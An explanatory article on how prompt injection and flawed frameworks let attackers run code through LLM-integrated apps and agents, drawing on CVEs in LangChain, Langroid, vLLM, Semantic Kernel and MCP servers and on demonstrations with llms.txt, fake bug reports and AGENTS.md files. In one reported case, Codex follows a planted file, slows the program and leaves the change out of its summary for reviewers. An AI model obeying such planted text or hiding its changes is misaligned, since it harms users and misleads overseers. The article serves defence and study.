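# Remote code execution risks in web services and app frameworks that embed large language models

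## What is an LLM-integrated app, and what is remote code execution?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. Many web services are now LLM-integrated apps, which means they send a user's text to an LLM and act on the reply. For example, a shop's help desk might look up an order, a data-analysis site might query a database, and a coding assistant might run a short program.

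Remote code execution (RCE) is when an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. It is among the most serious outcomes in computer security because the code inherits the permissions of the program it runs in. It can usually read that program's files, use its passwords and contact other machines on the same internal network. RCE is far older than language models. An attacker can achieve it against an LLM-integrated app in two ways. They can use a prompt to make the model produce harmful code that the app then runs, or they can exploit an ordinary flaw in the software around the model, which requires no prompt.

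### The path of one request

Suppose a site lets visitors upload a spreadsheet and ask about it in plain English. One visitor types "what is the average of column B?" The browser sends the question to the app server, the machine that runs the site's program. That program checks who the visitor is, fetches the spreadsheet from storage, and passes the question and the spreadsheet to a framework, a code library that connects an app to a model, data and tools. LangChain and LlamaIndex are well-known frameworks.

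A model may struggle to answer a mathematical question directly, so frameworks often have the model write code that would solve the problem, then run that code (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*). To request the code, the framework uses a prompt template, a block of instructions that developers wrote in advance, with a gap for the question. In the spreadsheet app, the template might list the table's columns and request Python code that answers the question below. The framework inserts the visitor's words into the gap, producing one continuous piece of text.

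In many organisations, this prompt then goes to a gateway, a server such as LiteLLM that routes requests to several model providers and holds the API keys for them. A gateway lets developers change models without rewriting the app. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) used the public gateway OpenRouter to try seven models in the same test app, a concert-ticket assistant.

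The gateway forwards the prompt to an inference server, the software that loads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and computes the model's replies. Commercial providers run their own inference servers. An organisation that uses a downloadable model can run the server itself, often with the open-source program vLLM, but then has to secure it too.

The inference server splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates the reply one token at a time. Here the reply is a line of Python that takes the mean of column B. The line is still only text when it goes back through the gateway to the app server. There the framework extracts it and passes it to the Python interpreter, which runs it and returns a number that the visitor sees on the page. The code runs on the app's side, not inside the model. Unless the developers have added a sandbox,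 an environment meant to keep code from reaching the rest of the machine or the network, the code can reach everything the app server can.

What each machine holds varies from one deployment to the next, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Part | What it usually holds | Use to an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The visitor's session cookie | Access to one person's account |
| App server, including the framework | Database passwords, a key for the gateway or model provider, visitors' files | Access to all users' data and a foothold in the internal network |
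| Gateway | Keys for every model provider, often logs of prompts and replies | Model use at the organisation's expense, and a view of many apps' traffic |
| Inference server | Model weights, the prompts and replies in progress, credentials for model storage | Theft of the model or of conversations, and use of costly hardware |

The framework doesn't have its own row because it runs inside the app server's program. Any code it executes can read that program's secrets.

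Many apps never run code written by a model. Instead, the model often replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a function and its arguments for the app to run. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian gave their ticket assistant a single tool, which fetched a web address. The model supplied the address, the app made the request, and the model turned the result into a sentence for the user. An app is an agent when the model chooses which actions the software takes. It may go through many such rounds, with each result added to the next prompt. The tools can belong to the app or to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol.

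### Sources, sinks and taint

Security analysts already had terms for this kind of route, which they usually teach using SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a web page finds customers by surname, and the program behind it carelessly builds each query by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks. "Jones" causes no trouble, but if a visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database processes whatever follows as part of the command. The attacker may be able to read or change the whole database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C adds that such a flaw can even let the attacker run code as the database server.

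The search box in this example is the source, the point where untrusted data enters the program. The database call is the sink, an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input. Taint is the mark that an analysis puts on untrusted data to follow it from source to sink. Anything the program computes from tainted data becomes tainted too. If tainted data reaches a sink without an adequate check, the analyst has probably found a vulnerability.

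Developers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program fixes the structure of the query first and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database can never read that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that better recognition of malicious input did not solve the problem.

In the spreadsheet app, the source is the question box, the sink is the Python function that runs a string as code, and the model sits between them. Liu and colleagues define a vulnerable framework function in the same terms, as one that accepts user input, involves a model, and eventually executes code from either the model's reply or the input itself. The question about column B follows this path harmlessly, but a different question can make the app run harmful code.

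The model does make the route harder to trace. In the SQL case, an analyst can follow the attacker's text from variable to variable. A model's reply may depend entirely on that text without containing any of it, so it is safer to treat the whole reply as tainted if any part of the prompt was.

### Prompt injection, and why the model has no firm boundary

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms by who supplies the text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the app's main user and types instructions that are combined with more trusted ones from the app's designer. In the spreadsheet app, the developers expect a question about a table, but a visitor could instead request code that lists the server's files.

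In indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a document. The victim is often the person using the app. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. A cell in an uploaded spreadsheet could contain a hidden instruction in the same way.

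In August 2026, the software-security foundation OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its list of risks for LLM applications. The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns more than recorded losses, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) noted that few incidents were on record.

Prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value, and ordinary language does not. David C writes that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can put markers around untrusted text or label it as data. These measures help, but the markers and labels are just more text in the same prompt, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model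 Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they are not a hard security boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) formalizes this observation mathematically. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, in the same way for the developer's text and the visitor's, so the word "write" becomes the same vector whoever wrote it. Later layers then combine information across positions through attention, which computes weighted sums over both texts. The model derives its refusals and tool choices from those sums.

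How well could even an ideal observer tell from one of these vectors whose text it came from? If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 0 when their distributions are identical, which leaves the observer tossing a coin, and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Only in that last case does the error fall to zero. For the initial vectors some overlap is certain, since instructions and data share a vocabulary. For the vectors deeper in the network, which have absorbed context and position, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap.

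Their main theorem is that no mechanism working solely inside the shared computation can guarantee what they call Semantic-Faithful Control. This requires that two untrusted inputs with the same meaning lead to the same decisions about refusals, tools and stored memory, however the sender has encoded them. Part of the argument is that training covers finitely many examples, while there are endless ways to re-encode a request.

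The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed, and a model can still become much more resistant to them. The theorem also does not apply to designs that enforce the separation by other means, such as processing trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or having a program outside the model authorise tool calls.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that a less privileged attacker can induce to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable and advises designers to limit what a confused model can cause. In an app that runs generated code, a confused model could trigger any action the app server can perform.

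### Two classes of vulnerability

Records of such flaws commonly use three public labels. A CVE is an identifier that the MITRE corporation, or an organisation it has authorised, assigns to one vulnerability in a specific piece of software. CVSS is a score from 0 to 10 for how severe a vulnerability is, and NIST rates 9.0 and above as critical under the current versions. CWE is a catalogue of types of weakness. MITRE's *CWE List Version 4.20* has 944 entries, including SQL injection, which is CWE-89.

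CVE records vary in detail. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the US National Vulnerability Database now adds its own analysis only to some CVEs, chiefly those with known exploitation, those in software the federal government uses and those in critical software. The CWE catalogue of weaknesses has begun to cover models, with CWE-1427 for prompt injection and CWE-1426 for products that fail to check a generative model's output.

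*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) classifies vulnerabilities by whether an attacker has to go through the model, which none of these labels shows. An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit only through something the model outputs or decides. In the agent framework Langroid, for example, an attacker could induce the agent to put a malicious expression into its query plan, which the data library pandas then evaluated as code (CVE-2025-46725). An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is a flaw in software around a model that an attacker can exploit without involving the model. In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used model library, a crafted model file could run code when the library loaded it (CVE-2024-11394), because the library did not safely deserialize the file, or turn its stored bytes back into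 program objects.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attack would still work if the model never produced a token. The attack on Langroid would fail, but the attack on Transformers would still work, and no filter on prompts would have stopped it.

"In the loop" means that the attack passes through the model, not that the model itself is defective. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually doesn't create a new low-level flaw but carries an attacker's influence to a familiar sink. It can do so by writing code or a query, selecting a tool or its arguments, or producing text that other software mishandles. A bug's location is therefore not a reliable way to determine its class. Ma and colleagues classify a flaw in vLLM (CVE-2025-9141) as LLM-in-the-loop, even though it is in the inference server's own code, because that code parses tool calls out of the model's replies.

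## How does a prompt become running code on the app's server?

In an LLM-in-the-loop attack, the attacker may have access only to a text box. What they type can affect the server through a chain of five parts: the attacker's text, the prompt template around it, the model's output, a parser that extracts the usable piece of that output, and a sink that acts on it. Connecting these parts is dangerous even when each works as its developers intended, because whoever controls the input text gains some control over the sink.

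### The chain in a data-analysis app

The spreadsheet app's server program could handle a question in six lines of Python:

```python
prompt = TEMPLATE.format(columns=list(table.columns), question=question)
reply = ask_model(prompt)
code = extract_code(reply)
scope = {"table": table}
exec(code, scope)
show(scope["answer"])
```

The first line inserts the column names and the visitor's question into the template. Suppose the template requests Python code that stores its result under the name `answer`. The second line sends the prompt to the model. For "what is the average of column B?", the reply might contain a sentence of explanation and this line:

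```python
answer = table["B"].mean()
```

The parser here is `extract_code`, which discards the explanation and keeps the Python. The sink is `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs a string as a program. The last line shows the visitor the average.

Nothing in the program limits the generated code to averages. The `scope` variable gives that code access to the table but doesn't confine the code to it, because Python automatically makes its built-in functions available too, including the ones that open files and load other modules.

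Suppose a visitor asks, in ordinary English, for the server's environment variables, the settings where developers often keep API keys. The program puts this request into the same template. If the model complies, it writes Python code that reads the settings and stores them as `answer`. The parser extracts the code, `exec` runs it, and the page displays the keys instead of the average. Another request could produce code that downloads and starts the attacker's own program, giving the attacker lasting control of the server.

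The attacker in this example writes no code. Liu and colleagues point out that people with little knowledge of computer security can therefore mount such attacks. They add that many different prompts can lead a model to the same code, which makes it hard to stop the attack by inspecting prompts.

In a real framework, these few lines may be spread over several files. Liu and colleagues traced one such path in LangChain. A developer calls `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which returns an agent with ready-made prompt templates and a Python tool. When a visitor asks a question, the agent sends it to the model, and the tool eventually passes the reply to `exec`. The developer's program contains only the first call, so someone reviewing that program alone would not see the call to `exec`.

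### What makes a framework function vulnerable

Liu and colleagues searched frameworks for paths like this one with a tool called LLMSmith, which required a precise definition of what to look for. They expressed their definition of a vulnerable API, a framework function that can end up executing code from the model or the user, as a formula. In simplified notation, a function A is vulnerable if

A(I) → E(C), where C ∈ M(I) or C = I.

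Here I is the user's input, M(I) is the model's reply to it, C is a piece of code, and E is an operation that executes code. The arrow means that calling A on the input leads to the execution of C. In the LangChain example, A is the function that creates the agent, E is `exec`, and C comes from the model's reply.

When C = I, the function runs the user's own text. The model might only select the tool that runs it, or might not influence the execution at all. The function meets the definition either way, but Ma and colleagues classify its flaw as LLM-in-the-loop only if exploitation depends on the model.

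The formula also has no term for isolation. Auto-GPT, a popular agent, ran generated Python inside a Docker container, which separates a program from the host machine. Liu and colleagues counted this path as a false positive because the code couldn't reach the host's data or privileges. The definition is therefore best used to find possible vulnerabilities, which then need a check on what the executed code can reach.

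### Five forms of the attack

A model's output can also do harm without being program code. Ma and colleagues sorted 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities into five categories, according to how the surrounding software uses the model's output. Their counts cover publicly recorded flaws in open-source components, so they don't show how often attackers use each category.

| Form | What the model supplies | Cases | Where the harm usually occurs |
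|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | Code or a formula that the app evaluates | 20 | App server |
| Generated queries | A database query | 7 | Database |
| Tool calls | The choice of a tool, or its arguments | 7 | Machine that runs the tool |
| Rendered output | HTML, Markdown or other page content | 4 | Reader's browser |
| Parsed output | A structured reply that software interprets | 3 | Machine that runs the parser |

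**Generated code or expressions.** The spreadsheet app is an example, as is LangChain's LLMMathChain, one of the earliest public cases. LLMMathChain was meant to answer math questions, but it used `exec` to compute the answers. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), prompt injection could make it run arbitrary code in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131.

The sink can be harder to recognise than `exec`. In the Langroid flaw, the attacker's expression goes in a query plan field meant for a calculation on a table of results. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) traces this field, `dataframe_calc`, through the `compute_from_docs` function to pandas' `eval` function. An attacker could use the field to run commands on the host, though a developer might think of it as a formula. GitHub classified the flaw as code injection (CWE-94) in NVD's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability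 Database.

Langroid's developers responded in version 0.53.15 by sanitising the function's input and adding warnings to the documentation. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) claims only that this addresses "the most common attack vectors". An assessment attached to the record on the day of publication listed no known exploitation but rated the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total.

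**Generated queries.** Some apps let visitors question a database in plain English. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack that Pedro and colleagues demonstrated on a chatbot built with LangChain. LangChain had the model complete a template, extracted the SQL from the reply, and ran it on a PostgreSQL database. The chatbot's database account could read every table and execute any type of statement, so a visitor could ask for the whole table of users in an ordinary sentence and the model would write the query.

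Parameterised queries help little in this design, because the model writes the structure of the query as well as the values. The usual result is stolen or altered data. The attack becomes RCE only if the database account's privileges let a query start programs or write files that the server later runs.

**Tool calls.** In this form, the attacker exploits the model's choice of tool or arguments, so the model needn't write any code. For example, the security company Snyk found a flaw in mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP server that converts PDFs, web pages and other material into Markdown, a simple text format (*Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties*, 2025). In versions before 1.0.0, a crafted prompt could make the server's tool for retrieving Markdown files read any file on the host, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

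This flaw discloses files but does not by itself execute code, which is consistent with its medium severity score of 6.9. It could still expose a password or key that an attacker uses elsewhere.

In another MCP server, aws-mcp-server, a tool call could lead directly to execution. The server offers a tool for running commands that manage Amazon cloud services. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount Snyk's finding that the tool also accepted a second, unrelated command attached to the first (CVE-2025-5277). An attacker who influenced the model's arguments could add such a command, and the server would run it with its own privileges and cloud credentials. Developers often run MCP servers on their own machines, where an outsider can't contact them directly but can reach them through the model.

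**Rendered output.** If an app inserts a model's reply into a web page without neutralising any HTML in it, the user's browser may run a script contained in the reply. This is cross-site scripting, a long-established web vulnerability. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration against DeepSeek's chat interface in which the script could read the user's session token and cookies.

The script runs in a browser, not on the app's server, so defenders don't normally call this form RCE. It matters most when someone other than the attacker views the model's reply. For instance, an app might save the reply in a support ticket and later show it to an employee whose account has more privileges.

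**Parsed output.** Software often has to parse a model's reply before using it, and parsing can itself execute code. The vLLM flaw mentioned earlier (CVE-2025-9141) is in the parser for tool calls from Qwen3-Coder, a coding model. The model writes each argument as text, and the parser converts it to a suitable type, such as a number. For some arguments the parser used Python's `eval`, which can turn the text of a list into an actual list but will also run any other expression.

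CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, a copy of the GitHub advisory, lists three conditions for reaching this code. The operator must have enabled automatic tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the argument's type must be undefined or unrecognised. The flaw first appeared in vLLM 0.10.0, and the developers fixed it in 0.10.1.1.

The attacker's code runs on the inference server before the app receives the finished tool call, so an app that checks each call before acting on it would be too late to stop it.

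An attacker must be an authenticated user and get the model to pass their code as an argument, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), which gives a severity score of 8.8. In *CVE-2025-9141*, Red Hat cites the need for valid credentials as its reason for not rating the flaw critical. That requirement may offer less protection when an app uses its own credentials to forward text from anonymous visitors.

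### Sinks that don't look like code execution

Two agents examined in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, contained the danger developers expect from a tool named "run Python", but in places where a reviewer might not look for it.

One of them passed the model's reply to a template engine. Web programs use these engines to produce pages and messages by filling gaps in a fixed text, such as a space for the customer's name in a greeting. In Jinja2, a common engine for Python, the gaps can hold expressions as well as names. The engine evaluates each expression on the server and inserts the result.

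Developers can use the engine safely by writing the template in advance and passing in the model's reply as a value, which the engine treats as plain text. The agent instead used the reply as the template itself, a flaw called server-side template injection. An attacker could induce the model to include template expressions in its reply, and the engine would evaluate them. Some expressions can reach Python's more powerful functions and, through them, the operating system.

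Ordinary input can also reach the same kind of sink. OSV's *CVE-2025-1040* (2025) describes a component in AutoGPT versions up to 0.3.4 that passed user-supplied text to Jinja2 without adequate protection. The entry attributes the malicious text to the user and does not mention a model's reply. A prompt filter would therefore not help if an attacker could supply the text directly.

The other agent helped users search documents. It had three tools: an ordinary search with the Elasticsearch search engine, a web search, and an Elasticsearch search that checked permissions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe the attack in four steps:

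1. The attacker sends a request for a document search with permission checks, and includes a specially formed search term.
2. The model selects the permission-check tool, whose name matches the request, and copies the search term into its argument.
3. The agent looks up the tool by name and runs it with that argument.
4. The tool checks whether the argument contains a particular label. If it does, the tool splits the text at a colon and passes the part after it to `eval`.

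The attacker's expression then runs on the server. The sink was in the permission-check tool, and the agent's developers have since fixed the flaw. The third step also makes the flaw hard to find by reading the program, because no line of code calls the tool directly. The agent chooses it at run time from a name in the model's reply.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found another agent that evaluated any text between square brackets in the model's reply as code. They note that some developers run their code-execution tools in separate containers but leave vulnerable sinks in other components, such as output parsers. Isolating the tool does not protect the server if the parser also runs code.

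### A current case: Semantic Kernel

Flaws of this type continue to appear in major frameworks. Microsoft (2026) described two that its researchers found in Semantic Kernel, its own open-source framework for building agents. Both let a prompt injection lead to code execution on the host, but in quite different ways.

The researchers demonstrated the flaw CVE-2026-26030 with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework narrows its list to hotels in that city, then ranks them by how closely they match the request.

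To narrow the list, the framework built a short Python function as text, pasted the city name between quotation marks, and passed the text to `eval`. This is the same mistake as in the surname search that illustrated SQL injection. An attacker could get the model to supply a "city" that closed the quotation early and continued with Python code. Semantic Kernel checked the text for dangerous operations before evaluating it, but the researchers found a way around the check. With a single prompt, they made the agent's machine open the Windows calculator, a common, harmless way to show that an attacker could have started any program.

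MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected only Semantic Kernel agents that used the search tool with the framework's in-memory data store and default filter settings, and the attacker also needed a way to influence the agent's input. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.39.4 of the Python package.

The case doesn't fit neatly into one category of Ma and colleagues' taxonomy. The model supplies only an argument for a tool, as in a tool-call attack, but the framework turns that argument into an expression and evaluates it. A developer who looked only for places where the model writes code could miss this case.

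The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let the model write files to the host without using `eval` there. Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs generated Python in a cloud sandbox with its own file system, separate from the host that runs the agent. Helper functions on the host move files in and out of the sandbox. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and the helper did not restrict the location.

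An injected prompt could make the model create a harmful script inside the sandbox, where the script could not affect the host. It could then make the model call the download helper to save the script in the host's Windows Startup folder, so the script would run the next time a user signed in.

The sandbox worked as designed, but the helper let the model move files past it. Microsoft fixed this in version 1.71.0 by removing the helper from the model's list of tools and adding a check on file locations for developers who call it themselves.

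### Does the model create the flaw?

Microsoft's researchers conclude that the model in these attacks is "behaving exactly as designed" and that the vulnerability lies in how frameworks and tools trust its output. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian similarly view the model as a carrier. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* says that passing a model's output to other software is similar to giving users indirect access to additional functions, because a prompt can control that output.

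The CWE catalogue has an entry for the failure to check a model's output, MITRE's *CWE-1426*. A working group on AI wrote it in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it quickly, intending to add to it later. One of its examples is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model returned, which led to cross-site scripting.

Yet MITRE discourages analysts from assigning CWE-1426 to actual vulnerabilities. In the April 2025 version of the entry, it advises them to look for a better-known underlying weakness. If a product feeds a model's output directly into a component that executes code, MITRE recommends CWE-94, the label used in the records for Langroid and Semantic Kernel. As a result, a search of vulnerability records for CWE-1426 alone will miss many relevant cases.

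MITRE compares many prompt-injection vulnerabilities to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text and later builds a query from it. Developers may wrongly trust that text because it comes from the program's own storage, and they can make the same mistake with a model's reply. MITRE also cautions that research on AI weaknesses has focused much more on attacks and their effects than on root causes.

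Ma and colleagues give the model a larger role, describing LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities as threats that models cause. Part of this disagreement is about the word "cause". If each app used an ordinary web form instead of a model, Semantic Kernel's filter would have the same flaw when the form passed it a city name, so there the model only carries the attacker's text. The command injection in aws-mcp-server would also remain, but an outsider might have no way to reach it. The spreadsheet app depends most on the model, because without one to translate an English request for the server's keys into code, `exec` would just report an error.

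The choice of model also affects how likely an attack is to succeed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried seven models in their ticket assistant, keeping the same insecure app design, and found that susceptibility varied substantially. A more resistant model can therefore reduce the risk, but it doesn't remove the sink, so a successful prompt can still reach it.

Developers can repair the software around the model, as the fixes for Langroid, vLLM and Semantic Kernel all did. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool argument that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. In the hotel agent, that would mean handling the word "Paris" as cautiously as text from an anonymous web form.

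## Can an attacker start the attack without talking to the app?

Yes, an attacker can, because the model reads more than the user's question. The app may add an uploaded file, a web page, a tool's result or a note saved earlier to the same prompt. Anyone who wrote part of that text may be able to steer the output that reaches the sink, even without an account on the app.

Greshake and colleagues developed this idea in 2023, when most people assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. They demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test apps. They compared processing retrieved text to arbitrary code execution, because planted instructions could change what an app did and which functions it called. That comparison was about control of the model. Planted text leads to RCE in the usual sense only if it enters the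 prompt, the model follows it, and the resulting output can reach a sink in the app.

Indirect injection also weakens defences that depend on knowing who the user is. For example, only authenticated users can exploit the vLLM parser flaw, but if a legitimate user's agent reads a malicious page, the resulting request to vLLM carries that user's credentials.

### Uploaded files and tables

The first line of the spreadsheet app's code puts the table's column names into the prompt, and whoever made the spreadsheet chose those names. Suppose a supplier sends a price list with an instruction in place of one heading, and an employee uploads it and asks for an average. The prompt then contains both the supplier's instruction and the employee's question. If the model follows the instruction, the app passes the resulting Python to `exec` as usual. This program never includes the cells in the prompt,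 but many apps include a few sample rows, and an app that summarises documents has to include their text.

Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* examined agents that combine document upload, code execution and internet access. It concluded that attackers could exploit weaknesses in these agents to run unauthorised code, insert malicious content into files and leak sensitive information.

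An attacker can also plant a prompt injection in a codebase that an agent will read. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute tested this on a task that vendors advertise as a defensive use of agents, checking an untrusted open-source library for security problems. Their injection made the agent run an attacker's commands on the host machine. Developers can't withhold the untrusted text, because the agent has to read the library to check it.

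### Retrieved web pages

A site's owner controls most of a page, but visitors can often add comments or reviews, and anyone can register a lapsed domain. The model usually reads the page during a task, before it selects the agent's next action. A hostile page can lead to code execution if the agent also has a tool for running commands, or if the app runs the model's reply as code. The ticket assistant described earlier could only fetch web addresses, so a hostile page might misdirect its requests but would need another flaw to run code.

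People who visit the same page may see nothing wrong. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) cites the "parallel-poisoned web", a technique that the security company JFrog published in August 2025, in which a site recognises an agent and sends it a different page from the one people see. It also reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, has observed indirect prompt injection through web content in the wild.

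### The llms.txt demonstration

In 2026, researchers at Pandex got agents at large companies to run their code without planting any instructions. They used llms.txt, a guidance file that websites publish for AI agents. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). The file contains a title, a short summary and annotated links to important pages. On software companies' sites, it often includes installation commands so that an agent doesn't have to read the full documentation.

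Those commands refer to packages and domains by name, and some of the names have no owner. A company may have renamed a package, mistyped its name or let a domain expire, or a model may have invented the name while writing the documentation. Anyone can register these names.

The researchers examined guidance files from 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. TechRadar reports 8,265 files, while Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565. The files contained 237 outdated or incorrect references, including names in six package registries and abandoned subdomains on hosting services. Files on 120 sites pointed to at least one unregistered name, according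 to TechRadar.

The researchers published Python and Node packages under some of the names. Each package contacted the researchers' server when someone installed it. The contact demonstrated code execution, because package managers can run a package's code during installation, with the permissions of whoever started the installation.

The first response came four minutes after the packages went live. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) reports that the researchers traced it to a Fortune 500 company. TechRadar reports that "a few dozen more" followed, which could mean companies or installations. It lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents involved.

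The demonstration shows that agents will install such packages in real corporate environments, but its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. Security scanners also download and run new packages automatically, so the number of responses alone would not show how many agents were deceived.

It also differs from ordinary prompt injection because the companies wrote the instructions in good faith, and the researchers controlled only the packages that the names pointed to. A filter that looks for malicious instructions in the file would find none. A human developer who copied the same command would have installed the same package, so this is partly a conventional supply-chain attack, in which the attacker compromises something the victim's software depends on. The agent makes the attack faster and removes the chance for a person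 to notice that the package is new.

Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one case where someone had already used the method with real malware. 三村 describes it as a malicious package in the npm registry connected with Clerk, a login service.

It is less certain how many agents read these files. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of them from its July 2026 crawl and found that a plugin had produced two thirds and that a few contained prompt injections. But webhosting.today cites server-log studies in which crawlers rarely requested the file, and a statement from Google that no AI system formally uses it. The attack doesn't depend on crawlers, though, only on an agent opening the file while looking for installation instructions.

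### Tool descriptions and results from MCP servers

When an app connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The app normally puts this list into the prompt so that the model can choose among the tools. A malicious description can therefore influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool it describes. For example, it might include an instruction to use a different tool, such as one that runs shell commands, before answering any question. The server's operator can change the descriptions after a developer has reviewed and approved them.

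The other kind is the result of a tool call, which the model reads after the call. Someone with no connection to the server may have written it. A non-malicious server that fetches emails or content from a code-hosting site will pass on whatever strangers have sent or posted.

In either case, code runs only if the agent has a way to execute it, which can be a tool on another server. For example, suppose an agent uses the flawed command tool in aws-mcp-server and also reads web pages. A hostile page could get the model to add an extra command, which the server would run on the developer's machine. A later section covers VIPER-MCP, a scanner that looks for flaws in MCP servers.

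Installing a malicious MCP server is a more direct risk. Many apps start the server as a program on the same machine, so its code runs as soon as the app launches it. This attack doesn't involve the model, and checking the tool descriptions wouldn't prevent it.

### Error messages and bug reports

Developers often ask coding agents to investigate errors. The text of an error can come from an outsider, because software records what people send to it and many public projects let anyone file a bug report. The model reads this text when it starts to diagnose the problem, and it usually already has a tool for running commands.

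Researchers at Tenet Security used a single fake bug report to hijack coding assistants and run an attacker's code on a developer's machine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes an attack in which the instructions were in a GitHub issue. When the user asked Codex to investigate the issue, the agent followed them and came under the attacker's remote control. Codex could reach only an approved list of internet domains in this test, but the list was broad enough to allow the connection.

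An error message can also start an attack without containing an obvious instruction. Falcon Internet describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security programme 0DIN against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker publishes a repository with normal-looking setup instructions. Its package installs properly but then fails with a plausible error. The agent tries to fix the error by running an initialisation script, which looks up a text record in the domain name system and uses it to download a harmful program. That program gives the attacker a command line on the machine.

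The repository never contains the harmful program, so scanning its files would not reveal it. 0DIN describes the final step as "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated".

### Stored memory and instruction files

Some agents save notes from one conversation and add them to the prompts of later ones. An attacker who can't write to this memory directly may be able to use a web page or document to make the model save an instruction there. The model then reads the instruction in later sessions, even after the user has closed the original page. Greshake and colleagues described this kind of persistence in 2023. The instruction could cause code to run in any later session that has a suitable tool, even if the session that saved it had none.

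Coding agents have a similar channel in AGENTS.md, a project file that holds standing instructions for them. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised Go library that checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program under development and to leave the change out of its summary for reviewers.

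The attacker in this test could already run code, because the library was part of the build. The injection also let the attacker change the developer's own program and hide the change from the people who would approve it. A more harmful change could give the attacker access wherever the company later deployed that program.

### Whose machine runs the code?

Reports of these attacks often use "remote code execution" without distinguishing between quite different machines.

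| Demonstration | What the agent read | Where the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Pandex | Installation commands in llms.txt | Agents' environments inside corporate networks |
| Tenet Security | A fake bug report | A developer's machine |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Setup instructions and an error | A developer's machine |
| AI Now Institute | A third-party codebase | The machine hosting the agent |
| Embrace The Red | A GitHub issue | A container in OpenAI's cloud |
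| NVIDIA | An AGENTS.md file | Codex's environment, with changes to the developer's program |

The accounts of the Pandex test don't specify the type of machine. An agent's environment could be an employee's laptop, a server that builds software or an isolated container, and an intruder would gain very different things from each.

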